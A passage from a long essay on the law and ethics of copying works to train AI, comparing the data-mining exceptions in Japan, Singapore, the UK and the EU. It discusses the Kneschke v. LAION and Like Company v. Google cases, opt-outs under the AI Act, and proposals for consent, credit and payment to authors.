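Article 30-4 applies to companies as well as researchers and does not require lawful access to the work. Its main limit is that the exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. The usual example is a database sold for computer analysis. A company that copied the database for that purpose would be taking what the owner sells, even if nobody read the contents for pleasure.

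Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs applied these rules to generative models in *General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan* (2024). It considers that the purpose of training is not normally to let people enjoy a work's expression. But the exception no longer applies if that is one of the developer's purposes, even alongside others. The agency's examples include further training on a small set of works to make a model reproduce their creative expression. It takes a similar view of copying articles so that a chatbot can repeat their wording.

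Under this guidance, a developer who trained a model on one romance novelist's books to reproduce her scenes would need her permission, but one who wanted only her style might not. The agency thinks that losing sales to new books in her style would not ordinarily count as unreasonable harm, although some members of the committee behind the guidance disagreed. Official opinion in Japan is therefore mostly against the theory of market dilution that Judge Chhabria endorsed.

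A notice forbidding AI training does not by itself prevent a developer from relying on the exception. Evading a technical block such as robots.txt can count against a developer, but mainly where the circumstances suggest that the owner plans to sell the site's contents as a database for analysis. The agency also warns developers against knowingly collecting works from pirate sites, but mainly treats this as a reason to hold them responsible if their models later produce infringing output. The agency's guidance does not bind Japanese courts.

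### Singapore: analysis that contracts cannot forbid

Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 is more explicit about machine learning. Section 243 defines computational data analysis to include using a work as an example of a type of information to improve a computer program, and gives the illustration of training a program to recognise images. The definition seems to cover generative training too, because a language model's developer uses novels as examples of text, although the illustration does not involve a generative program.

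Section 244 lets anyone, including a company, copy works for such analysis. The copier must have lawful access to the works and may not use the copies for anything else. They may share the copies only so that others can verify the results or collaborate on related research. This limit would be a problem for a public collection like Common Crawl. The exception does not apply if the copier knew the source was an infringing copy, or got it from a website they should have known was flagrantly infringing.

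Section 187 voids any contract term that restricts this freedom. A subscriber who ignores a clause against data mining still has lawful access, although someone who gets around a paywall does not. Britannica's ban on "computer analysis" without its consent would therefore not prevent a lexicographer in Singapore with lawful access to the site from counting how often it uses "set in".

### The United Kingdom: non-commercial research

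The British exception, section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act, dates from 2014 and applies only if the sole purpose is non-commercial research. The researcher needs lawful access to the work, must acknowledge it where that is practical, and may not pass on the copy without permission. As in Singapore, a contract cannot override the exception. A university linguist could count the phrasal verbs in newspapers to which her library subscribes, even if the subscription terms forbid it. A dictionary publisher could not rely on section 29A to do the same for its next edition, and it is unclear whether COBUILD, a joint project of a publisher and a university, would qualify.

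The UK government has considered a much broader rule. In a consultation that ended in February 2025, it set out four options: leaving the law alone, requiring licences in all circumstances, allowing data mining for any purpose, and allowing it unless the copyright owner objected. The government originally preferred the last option, according to its *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Impact Assessment*. Its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), presented to Parliament on 18 March, abandoned that preference and endorsed none of the four. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the government found too little evidence and too much variation between countries, and there is now no proposal for an exception covering AI training.

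A company that copies protected works in the United Kingdom for commercial AI training still needs a licence, according to Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026). A week before the government's report, the House of Lords had recommended that the government put licensing first and reject an exception for commercial text and data mining, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed*.

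The blog post *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published* says that the government's report compares British law with that of the EU, the United States, Japan, Singapore and India, and concludes that the British approach favours rights holders more. This may help rights holders less than it appears, because a developer can train its model in another country. Getty dropped its training claim against Stability AI because of this problem.

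### The European Union: two exceptions and an opt-out

The EU's 2019 copyright directive defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as "patterns, trends and correlations". Article 3 allows research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, including universities, libraries and museums, to copy works for mining in scientific research. Article 4 lets anyone mine works for any purpose unless the owner has expressly reserved that right. For material publicly available online, the reservation should be machine-readable. Each member state puts these rules into its own law.

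| Exception | Who may copy | Permitted purpose | Lawful access required | Whether the owner can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Article 30-4 | Anyone | Any purpose except enjoying the work's expression | No | Not by a notice alone |
| Singapore, section 244 | Anyone | Computational data analysis | Yes | No |
| UK, section 29A | Anyone | Non-commercial research | Yes | No |
| EU, Article 3 | Research and heritage institutions | Scientific research | Yes | No |
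| EU, Article 4 | Anyone | Any text and data mining | Yes | Yes, by opting out |

Where the last column is "No", an owner can still charge for access to her work, but she can't forbid analysis by someone who already has lawful access.

The opt-out in Article 4 resembles the easy opt-outs that Sag favours. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) defends Article 4 as a compromise but argues that unrestricted mining could bring larger economic gains. He points out that copyright still protects authors against infringing output, whatever the rules on training. However, this does not protect them from market dilution.

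### *Kneschke v. LAION*

Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* describes how LAION, a German non-profit organisation, created a public dataset that developers can use to train image generators. The dataset contains links to more than 5.85 billion pictures, with matching descriptions. While building it, LAION downloaded a photograph by Robert Kneschke from a stock agency's website and used software to compare the image with its description. The agency's terms prohibited automated downloading.

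The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim in September 2024. IPWatchdog's *German Court Says Non-Commercial AI Training Data Meets Scientific Research Exception* (2024) stresses that the dispute concerned copying a picture to build a dataset, not training a model. Because the court relied on the research exception, it did not have to decide whether the agency's terms were a valid opt-out, but it was inclined to think they were. It considered it contradictory to let developers build models that understand language without requiring them to use such models to read an owner's refusal.

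Hamburg's Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025 and held that both mining exceptions covered LAION's copy, as the law firm Freshfields explains. According to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case*, comparing a picture with its description was itself an analysis to obtain information, so the court did not need to decide whether training a generative model would also qualify. The title of Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* is therefore misleading.

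The appeal court rejected the opt-out because Kneschke had not shown that when LAION made the copy, in the second half of 2021, a machine could read a refusal written in ordinary language. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* (2025) reports that LAION could rely on the research exception even though commercial companies might use the dataset.

That last point worries owners, since they can't opt out of research mining. A company could wait for a non-profit to copy works under Article 3 and then use the results. This strategy is limited in LAION's case, because a developer that wants to train on the pictures has to download them from the links and needs its own defence for those copies. A non-profit that handed over the pictures themselves would pose a greater problem. The definition of research may also matter, and Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Mission without definition no more?* observes that EU legislation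 gives little formal guidance on it.

Preiss (2025) reports in *Laion AI image scraping row escalates* that Kneschke has taken the case to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. Hogan Lovells lists it as pending.

### *Like Company v. Google*

The first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice concerns a July 2023 article on a website belonging to Like Company. The article reported that the Hungarian singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. Someone later asked Google's Gemini chatbot to summarise it. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), the summary described a special pool 25 metres long and critics' objections, neither of which appeared in the article.

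The press publisher Like Company sued Google in Budapest. It relied on a separate right that the 2019 directive gives press publishers over the online use of their publications, and did not claim copyright in its articles. In April 2025 the Hungarian court referred four questions to the Court of Justice, which heard the case in March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. Two questions concern training and two concern the answers given by Google's chatbot.

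Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser to the Court of Justice of the European Union, published his opinion on 3 November 2026. He recommended that the judges decline to answer the questions about training. According to the court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and training is not an "online use" under the publishers' right. He nevertheless concluded that Article 4 generally permits developers to train language models on protected works. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he warns that some of his views on these hypothetical questions are provisional.

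Szpunar distinguished the facts in a news article, which Google may repeat in the chatbot's answers, from the article's expression. Google can infringe if Gemini evades a paywall or a block on scraping to get an article, or if an answer reuses the article's expression so recognisably that a reader no longer needs the original. The second test is close to Judge Cote's reasoning in the Meltwater case. Szpunar doubted that the dolphin summary met it, which is unsurprising because the summary's invented swimming pool could not have reused the article's expression.

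The judges are deliberating and don't have to follow his advice. If they accept his view that the training questions are inadmissible, they may not decide whether Article 4 covers training.

### Whether training counts as mining

The directive's wording favours Szpunar, because a language model's parameters record patterns and correlations in text, and the definition of mining is not limited to information people can read. The European Commission's executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, has also said that the exception covers AI training, according to CEPA, a policy institute. CEPA adds that the European Parliament has been exploring whether to make developers license copyrighted material.

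The opposing argument is that mining produces information about works, while generative training produces a machine that writes or draws. The Munich court that ruled for GEMA made a similar distinction. According to the editorial summary on Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's legal database, the mining exception covers copies made while assembling training data but not copies made while training the model. This would make the exception nearly useless to developers, since they assemble the data to train on it.

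A stronger objection comes from the three-step test, an international rule that the EU applies to its copyright exceptions. An exception must cover only certain special cases, not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and not unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests. The IPKat's *TDM exceptions don't allow all unlicensed AI development* (2025) uses the test to argue that mining exceptions do not permit every kind of unlicensed AI development. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Training Data, Market Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room* argues that the test restricts training more than most participants in the debate acknowledge.

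Whether the exception covers generative AI training depends largely on whether market dilution conflicts with a work's normal exploitation. Another post, Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Are the European TDM Exceptions Applicable to GenAI Training?*, warns that authors may gain little from winning this argument, because developers could train on open-access material instead. The warning is sound, since a model trained that way would still have taken most of the sales lost by the romance novelist in the earlier example. She would have been better off if developers had paid her for a licence, but a ruling against the exception would not require them to license her books.

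Szpunar concluded that training passes the three-step test, but he recommended that the Court of Justice leave training for another case. Before he gave his opinion, *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* (Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2026) had urged the Court to be cautious. Following his recommendation would satisfy that request in one respect, but developers and authors would have to wait longer for an answer.

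### Opting out and the AI Act

If Article 4 does cover training, an author's protection depends on whether her opt-out works. According to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), Szpunar accepts opt-outs through robots.txt and Google-Extended, a setting that lets website owners refuse the use of their pages for Gemini. He would also accept a refusal in a site's terms of use if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. The same wording could therefore have been ineffective in 2021, as the Hamburg appeal court held, and be effective now.

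This gives robots.txt more force in Europe than Judge Stein gave it under American anti-circumvention law. A European developer that ignores a valid opt-out loses the mining exception and needs another defence for its copies. Cornelißen also reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to honour a shared robots.txt signal against AI training.

Article 53 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs under Article 4 of the copyright directive. Providers must also publish a summary of their training content. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and providers that breach them can be fined up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

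The Act's preamble says that providers selling models in the EU should meet the copyright duty wherever they trained them. That would stop a developer from avoiding European opt-outs by training in California, although a preamble cannot create a binding obligation by itself. The Act also supports Szpunar's reading of Article 4, since lawmakers would have had little reason to mention mining opt-outs unless they thought mining was relevant to training.

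Owners may still struggle to find out whether a provider has respected their opt-out. Under the Commission's template for the summary, large providers list only the most heavily scraped tenth of website domains, so a photographer with a small site may never learn that a crawler ignored her opt-out. An opt-out applies only to copies made later, and it cannot remove a picture from a model already trained on it. A robots.txt file covers only the website that hosts it, and a novelist can add one to her own site but not to other sites that quote her.

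Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, challenges Szpunar's claim that the power to block scraping puts news publishers in a strong bargaining position. Szpunar himself notes that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, so blocking them may affect how a site appears in search results. Schrepel argues that a publisher that blocks Google may lose most of its readers, while Google can get the news from someone else. This argument is convincing for chatbots that retrieve articles but less so for training, because a publisher can use Google-Extended to opt out of training without blocking the search crawler.

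### The same copying under different laws

A company that wanted to count the word "harbour" in a million novels would have a stronger legal defence in Japan or Singapore than in the United States. In either country, it would not have to show that its purpose was transformative or produce evidence about the market for novels. In Singapore it would need lawful access to the books. In the EU it would need lawful access too, and would have to leave out any books whose copyright owners had opted out. In Britain it would need licences, though a university could do the same counting without them.

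Some of these statutes also require lawful access to the works being copied. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup held that training Anthropic's models was fair use, but the mining exceptions in the EU and Singapore would not have covered training on pirated files, because Anthropic had no lawful access to them. Japan has no such condition, so even downloading the pirated files might have been lawful there if Anthropic had done so only to train its models.

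Competition with the owner matters less under Singapore's section 244 than under fair use. In Singapore, a company like Ross with lawful access to Westlaw could have analysed the headnotes itself and argued that the statute contains no test of market harm. In Japan, Thomson Reuters could have replied that Ross had unreasonably harmed its interests, and in the EU it could have invoked the three-step test or opted out. Judges applying the Japanese test or the three-step test would face much the same dispute over substitution and dilution as American judges do under the fourth factor.

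The exceptions permit copying for analysis, but none permits a developer to deliver a novel to its users. An author can therefore still sue if a model outputs their book nearly word for word. A developer could also lose if a court agreed with the Munich judges that a model can be a copy.

Training a model in a country with a generous exception does not guarantee legal safety elsewhere. In July 2026 a German court, LG München I (2026), ordered a defendant to stop copying a group of songs in the United States without permission to train a music model. Each breach of the order carries a fine of up to €250,000 or up to six months' detention.

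## Ethical arguments: consent, credit, payment and public benefit

A company that counts the words in a million novels needs licences in Britain but not in Japan. The novelists are in the same position either way, so the law doesn't determine whether the company treats them fairly. Judge Alsup let Anthropic train on books it had bought second-hand, which may seem unfair because their authors earned nothing from those sales. A researcher who gets past a website's bot check to count how often "harbour" appears there can break the law without harming anyone.

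The moral case for computational analysis has four premises:

1. Facts about published works belong to everyone.
2. Copying a work takes nothing away from its author.
3. The public gains knowledge from the analysis.
4. Nobody could do the work if it required permission from millions of owners.

If all four are true, the copying does some good, wrongs no one and could not happen any other way.

### Testing the premises

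The first premise fits dictionaries, search indexes and word counts, which show how people write or where a word appears, but not the Wayback Machine, which shows readers the page itself. It fits a generative model only as far as the model has learned general patterns rather than particular passages. Even where the premise holds, everyone's freedom to know how often a novel mentions fog doesn't entitle anyone to steal a copy to count the mentions.

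The second premise is literally true of all copying, including piracy, because the author still has her book. It is useful only if it means that the copying leaves her no worse off. That is nearly always true of dictionaries and searchable libraries, and search engines usually help the people whose pages they copy. But a web archive may reduce a newspaper's sales of old articles.

Generative models are the doubtful case. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* describes a 2025 survey in which 39 per cent of 258 published novelists said that generative AI had reduced their income. Many novelists depend on copywriting or translation, and this work is disappearing. These losses are real, but a model could do such work without having been trained on any novels, so the survey doesn't show that copying novels caused them.

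On the third premise, dictionaries print what their editors learn. COBUILD's publisher, for example, cannot withdraw the discovery that "set in" is used mostly of unpleasant things. Anyone can search HathiTrust or use the Ngram Viewer. People also learn a great deal by asking generative models questions, but what a developer extracts from books usually stays in private parameters, and the developer can raise the price of its model or withdraw it.

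The fourth premise is true of search engines and web archives, and probably of scanned libraries. It is weaker for dictionaries, since the compilers of the British National Corpus did ask for permission. For training, the U.S. Copyright Office says that whether licensing is feasible depends on the works and the system. It is easier to license the works needed to train a model that produces simple jingles than those needed for a leading language model. Even where asking people is difficult, the difficulty excuses not asking only if most of them would have agreed or if the use hardly affects them.

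### What authors say they want

Authors who object to AI training often say that they published their books for people to read and never agreed to this use. But critics can write hostile reviews and scholars can count a book's adverbs without the author's agreement. Publishing a book means giving up control over much of what others do with it, so the lack of consent matters mainly when a use can seriously affect the author.

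*AI Art is Theft* (2024), a philosophical paper, concludes that image generators involve "an unethical kind of labour theft". Downes, a writer on education, quotes the argument that developers who don't ask permission treat the artist "merely as a means". By itself, this argument would also condemn lexicographers, who use novelists' sentences for their own purposes without asking. To distinguish the two cases, it needs its further claim that image generators force many artists out of work, which dictionaries do not do to novelists.

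Most writers surveyed want developers to ask permission and pay. The Authors Guild's *AG AI Survey Reveals Authors Overwhelmingly Want Consent and Compensation* reports that 96 per cent of American writers surveyed said developers should need consent and should pay. *A Brave New World* reports a 2024 survey by ALCS, a British society that collects fees for writers, which received 13,574 responses. Of the respondents, 91 per cent wanted developers to ask permission, 87 per cent wanted credit and 96 per cent wanted payment if developers had already used their work.

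The surveys differ on whether money would be enough. In the British survey, 81 per cent of respondents would join a collective licence, which covers many authors' works at once, if individual licences were impractical. But *Australian Authors' Sentiment on Generative AI* (Liang, Barrington and colleagues, 2025) found that 79 per cent of 419 Australian authors and illustrators would not let developers train on their existing works even for payment. Of those who would accept money, half wanted at least $1,000 per work.

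The wording of the questions probably explains some of this difference. The Australians were deciding whether to allow training at all, while the British were asked about a case in which a society had secured payment and individual licences were not viable. Some British writers would take the money without approving of the use. One wrote that payment "can only be compensation for theft, not an implied retrospective licence." The society also has an interest in the result, since it would collect the fees.

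Views are more mixed elsewhere. In a survey by CLNZ, New Zealand's copyright licensing body, 77 per cent of respondents wanted payment for past training, but only 55 per cent clearly wanted it for future use. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Who Controls Knowledge in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that, of more than 850 academic book authors, most did not oppose generative AI, though they strongly favoured consent, credit and payment.

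People who volunteer for such surveys may be angrier than those who don't, but the opposition isn't confined to authors. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) found that 90 per cent of 212 members of the public and 64 per cent of 76 AI researchers and developers opposed training on copyrighted work without explicit consent. Participants were recruited through university email lists, social media and industry contacts, so the percentages may not hold for either group as a whole.

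### Whether silence counts as consent

A majority's wishes do not create a right. Most authors might like to ban hostile reviews, for example, but that would not entitle them to do so. The surveys are more relevant to the argument that an opt-out is sufficient consent. An opt-out treats silence as agreement, which is reasonable if most people would say yes when asked. A search engine can fairly assume that website owners agree, because they generally want people to find their pages.

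The same assumption is hard to defend when novels are used to train AI. In the Cambridge survey, 93 per cent of novelists said they would probably or definitely opt out. In the British writers' survey, 77 per cent did not know whether developers had trained on their work, and people cannot refuse a use they don't know about. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) adds that many owners don't trust developers to respect their choices.

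Website owners already distinguish between training and search. SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026) reports a scan of 4,367 robots.txt files from leading websites. It found that 639 files disallowed OpenAI's training crawler from at least some pages and 363 explicitly allowed it, while 292 disallowed its search crawler and 332 allowed it. Most files mentioned neither crawler, which could mean that their owners don't mind or that they have never thought about it.

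### Visitors sent back

Search engines give website owners something in return for copying their pages. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, measures this exchange by dividing the number of pages a company's crawlers fetch by the number of visitors its services send back. SEOmator, which sells search marketing tools, reports these figures for 2026:

| Company | Pages fetched per visitor, January | Pages fetched per visitor, October |
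|---|---|---|
| Google | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Anthropic | 47,778 | 484 |
| OpenAI | 1,308 | 782 |
| Perplexity | 111 | 4,049 |

Anthropic's ratio fell as Claude sent more people to the pages it cites, while Perplexity's rose because its crawling grew much faster than its referrals. OpenAI's ratio was 340 in September, but its October figure is misleading because ChatGPT's links had largely stopped showing where visitors came from, so Cloudflare missed many of those visits. Cloudflare's *The crawl before the fall… of referrals* warns that visits from Claude's own app also go uncounted. But missing data can hardly explain the whole gap between Anthropic and Google, because Cloudflare would have to miss more than 99 per cent of Claude's referrals for their ratios to match.

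The ratios also combine different activities. PPC Land's *Crawl to referral ratio* points out that a training crawler cannot send anyone to a website. The Ngram Viewer can't either, and few people think Google should send novelists visitors in return for counting their words. An author has a better complaint when a service answers a question that would otherwise have brought someone to her page. Website owners also pay to serve pages to crawlers, so those who get almost no visitors in return can fairly ask for a fee even if the crawler only collects facts.

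### Credit for evidence and for quotations

The OED names the source of each quotation it prints, while a language model usually can't identify the writing that shaped a particular answer. But lexicographers don't credit everyone whose sentences they use. The dictionary never printed most of the sentences that volunteers sent in, though they may have influenced its definitions.

By the dictionary's standard, an AI company should name an author when its model quotes or closely follows her work. It need not name every author whose writing helped the model learn that fog "rolls in". A service that looks up web pages to answer a question can reasonably give more credit, since it can identify the pages it used.

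*Dream machine* (2026) describes a more ambitious proposal from the start-up Musical AI, which wants to calculate how much each work contributed to an output and license it accordingly. This may be useful for music generated from a small catalogue, but it seems less useful to a novelist whose book made almost no difference to most answers. Some writers don't want credit, including one respondent to the British survey who did not want their name "associated with garbage".

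*Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) finds that the policy documents it reviewed treat the problem almost entirely as economic. The documents leave open whether removing authors' names from training data violates the right of attribution, which is a serious omission because paying authors does not give them credit.

### Value extraction

In the *Journal of the Copyright Society*, Bruni argues that training can harm authors even if nobody reads a model's output in place of their books. She calls this value extraction. Normally, a successful book helps pay for new ones, which copyright also protects. A model takes some of the value of a book's style and structure, but text it produces without enough human input cannot be copyrighted in the United States. The developer makes money from the model, but little or none of that money goes to the people whose writing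 made it useful. Bruni fears that this will eventually reduce the supply of new human work.

She acknowledges four limits to the argument. The law on AI authorship could change, and people can already own output they have shaped or edited enough. Publishers and platforms often keep much of the income from copyright, so stronger protection might not help most authors. It is too early to measure any decline in creative work. Culture has always allowed some borrowing without payment, and AI training may only be another example of this.

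The argument about incentives has another problem. A developer's profits don't give a romance novelist less reason to write her next book if she sells as many copies as before. Her incentive weakens if AI takes her readers or her other work, but Bruni says her own argument doesn't depend on this. Text that nobody owns isn't wasted, because anyone can use it.

Value extraction is more convincing as an argument about fairness. People who helped make a very profitable product can reasonably ask for a share of the proceeds, even if they have lost nothing. The median British author earned £7,000 in 2022, according to the Cambridge report, so even a small share could matter. But the same argument would apply to a commercial dictionary, whose publisher profits from sentences it never paid for. The case against AI companies is stronger when it cites both their profits and the losses of the people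 who supplied the material.

### Unpaid learning and the effect of scale

Defenders of training reply that writers and artists have always learned from one another without paying. Even if, as Brauneis says, they usually pay for the books they learn from, a reader who becomes a successful novelist doesn't pay again for what she learned. By this comparison, a developer would owe authors the price of a copy, not a share of its profits.

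Judge Chhabria rejected the analogy between training AI and teaching schoolchildren to write because it leaves out scale. Cybernetic Forests' *The Guild of St. Luke* contrasts a seventeenth-century painter, who might practise on a few dozen paintings, with an AI that trains on five billion images.

The number of copies alone does not make copying wrong. Michel and colleagues counted words in five million books, and no author would have been better off if they had used only one book. Scale matters more when people have accepted a practice because human limits kept its effects small. For example, novelists can tolerate an imitator who writes one book a year, but it doesn't follow that they should tolerate a machine that writes a thousand a day.

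### Who benefits from asking permission

Requiring permission could also have unfair results, because large companies are better able to negotiate and pay for it. *Governing Copyright Responsibly* cites a British government assessment that most reported deals are between large rights holders and large developers. The money may not reach authors, according to *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (Rijo, 2026). *Limitations of current copyright frameworks for large language models* argues that relying on licences could leave AI research on scientific papers to a few rich institutions.

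This reply is strongest for scholarship. Schneider, Zimmerman and Curylo (2026) describe the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's competing interests in *Working Group on Scholarly Content & Generative AI*. Some of its researchers want to train AI on scholarly writing, others at the university write it, and its publishing units hope to earn money from it. Academics seldom receive money for their articles, so a licence fee could make it harder for them to learn from one another's work and still not pay the authors.

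The argument that small developers can't afford licences is a weaker defence of the largest AI companies. Those companies can afford them, and free copying doesn't remove their advantage in computing power. An exemption for small or non-profit developers would address the problem without exempting everyone else.

### Five proposed settlements

Each of the main proposals answers some of these objections and leaves others open:

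| Proposal | Do authors consent? | Do they get credit? | Do they get paid? | Can small developers afford it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | Yes | If the terms require it | If the terms require it | Often not |
| Opt-out | Only if they know they can refuse | No | Not by itself | Yes |
| Collective licence | If they can stay out | Possibly | Yes | Depends on the price |
| Levy | No | No | Yes | Depends on the rate |
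| Public corpus | If it includes only free or donated books | A catalogue can name them | Usually not | Yes |

Opt-in gives authors the most control, and 86 per cent of all respondents to the Cambridge survey preferred it. It works best for new writing. *The Third Option* (2026) proposes that journals ask authors about AI training when accepting an article, because tracing the people who wrote older articles is expensive and many may not reply. An opt-out is much cheaper, but it treats silence as consent, even from people who may not know they have a choice.

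Collective licences reduce the number of negotiations. Gervais and Finlay (2026) argue in *Collective Management* that the bodies that manage these licences are well placed to help authors earn money from AI. Their paper appears on the website of the Copyright Clearance Center, which sells such licences. Sag doubts that the system used for music would work for language models. A music user can deal with a handful of societies, whereas an AI developer needs many kinds of material. Stephens notes in *Using Copyrighted Content to Train AI* that Canada alone has 36 copyright collectives. In the British writers' survey, 72 per cent wanted to keep a right to opt out of a collective licence, according to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey*. An opt-out would respect their wishes but leave gaps in the licence's coverage.

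A levy would charge developers and distribute the money, much as some countries charge for copying equipment to compensate authors for private copying. Similarly, a statutory licence would let developers use any work at a price set by a regulator, and authors couldn't refuse. A study for the European Parliament (2025) found that statutory licensing produced the greatest overall benefit under most of its assumptions, although users would bear most of the cost.

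The payments might be small. If developers paid $1 billion a year for a corpus of a trillion words, and every word earned the same amount, a 100,000-word novel would earn $100. Half of the Australian authors who would accept money wanted at least ten times as much. Regulators could give books a larger share, but then the owners of websites would get less.

Paying authors could also increase the competition they face from AI. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, model a website that sells both artists' pictures and images from an AI trained on them. An artist who can't cover her costs leaves and takes her training data with her. If the website pays nothing for that data, it must keep the price of artists' work low enough for her to make sales in order to keep her. If it shares its AI revenue with her, she may stay even when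 nobody buys her pictures. The website can then raise the price of artists' work and steer customers towards the AI.

In the model, both artists earn more, but the less skilled one loses all her customers. This result depends on her being able to withdraw her data, which a novelist can't do once a developer has trained on her book. It is therefore a stronger argument for caution about picture marketplaces than against paying novelists.

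Public corpora would help developers who can't afford private licences. Creative Commons' *Towards a Books Data Commons for AI Training* (2024) describes workshops on creating a widely available collection of digitised books. If such a collection contained only books that are out of copyright or whose authors had agreed to take part, it would remove the objection about consent, and a catalogue could credit every author. But a developer could still use the collection to build a model that writes romances, and a novelist who had kept her books out would have to compete with those romances.
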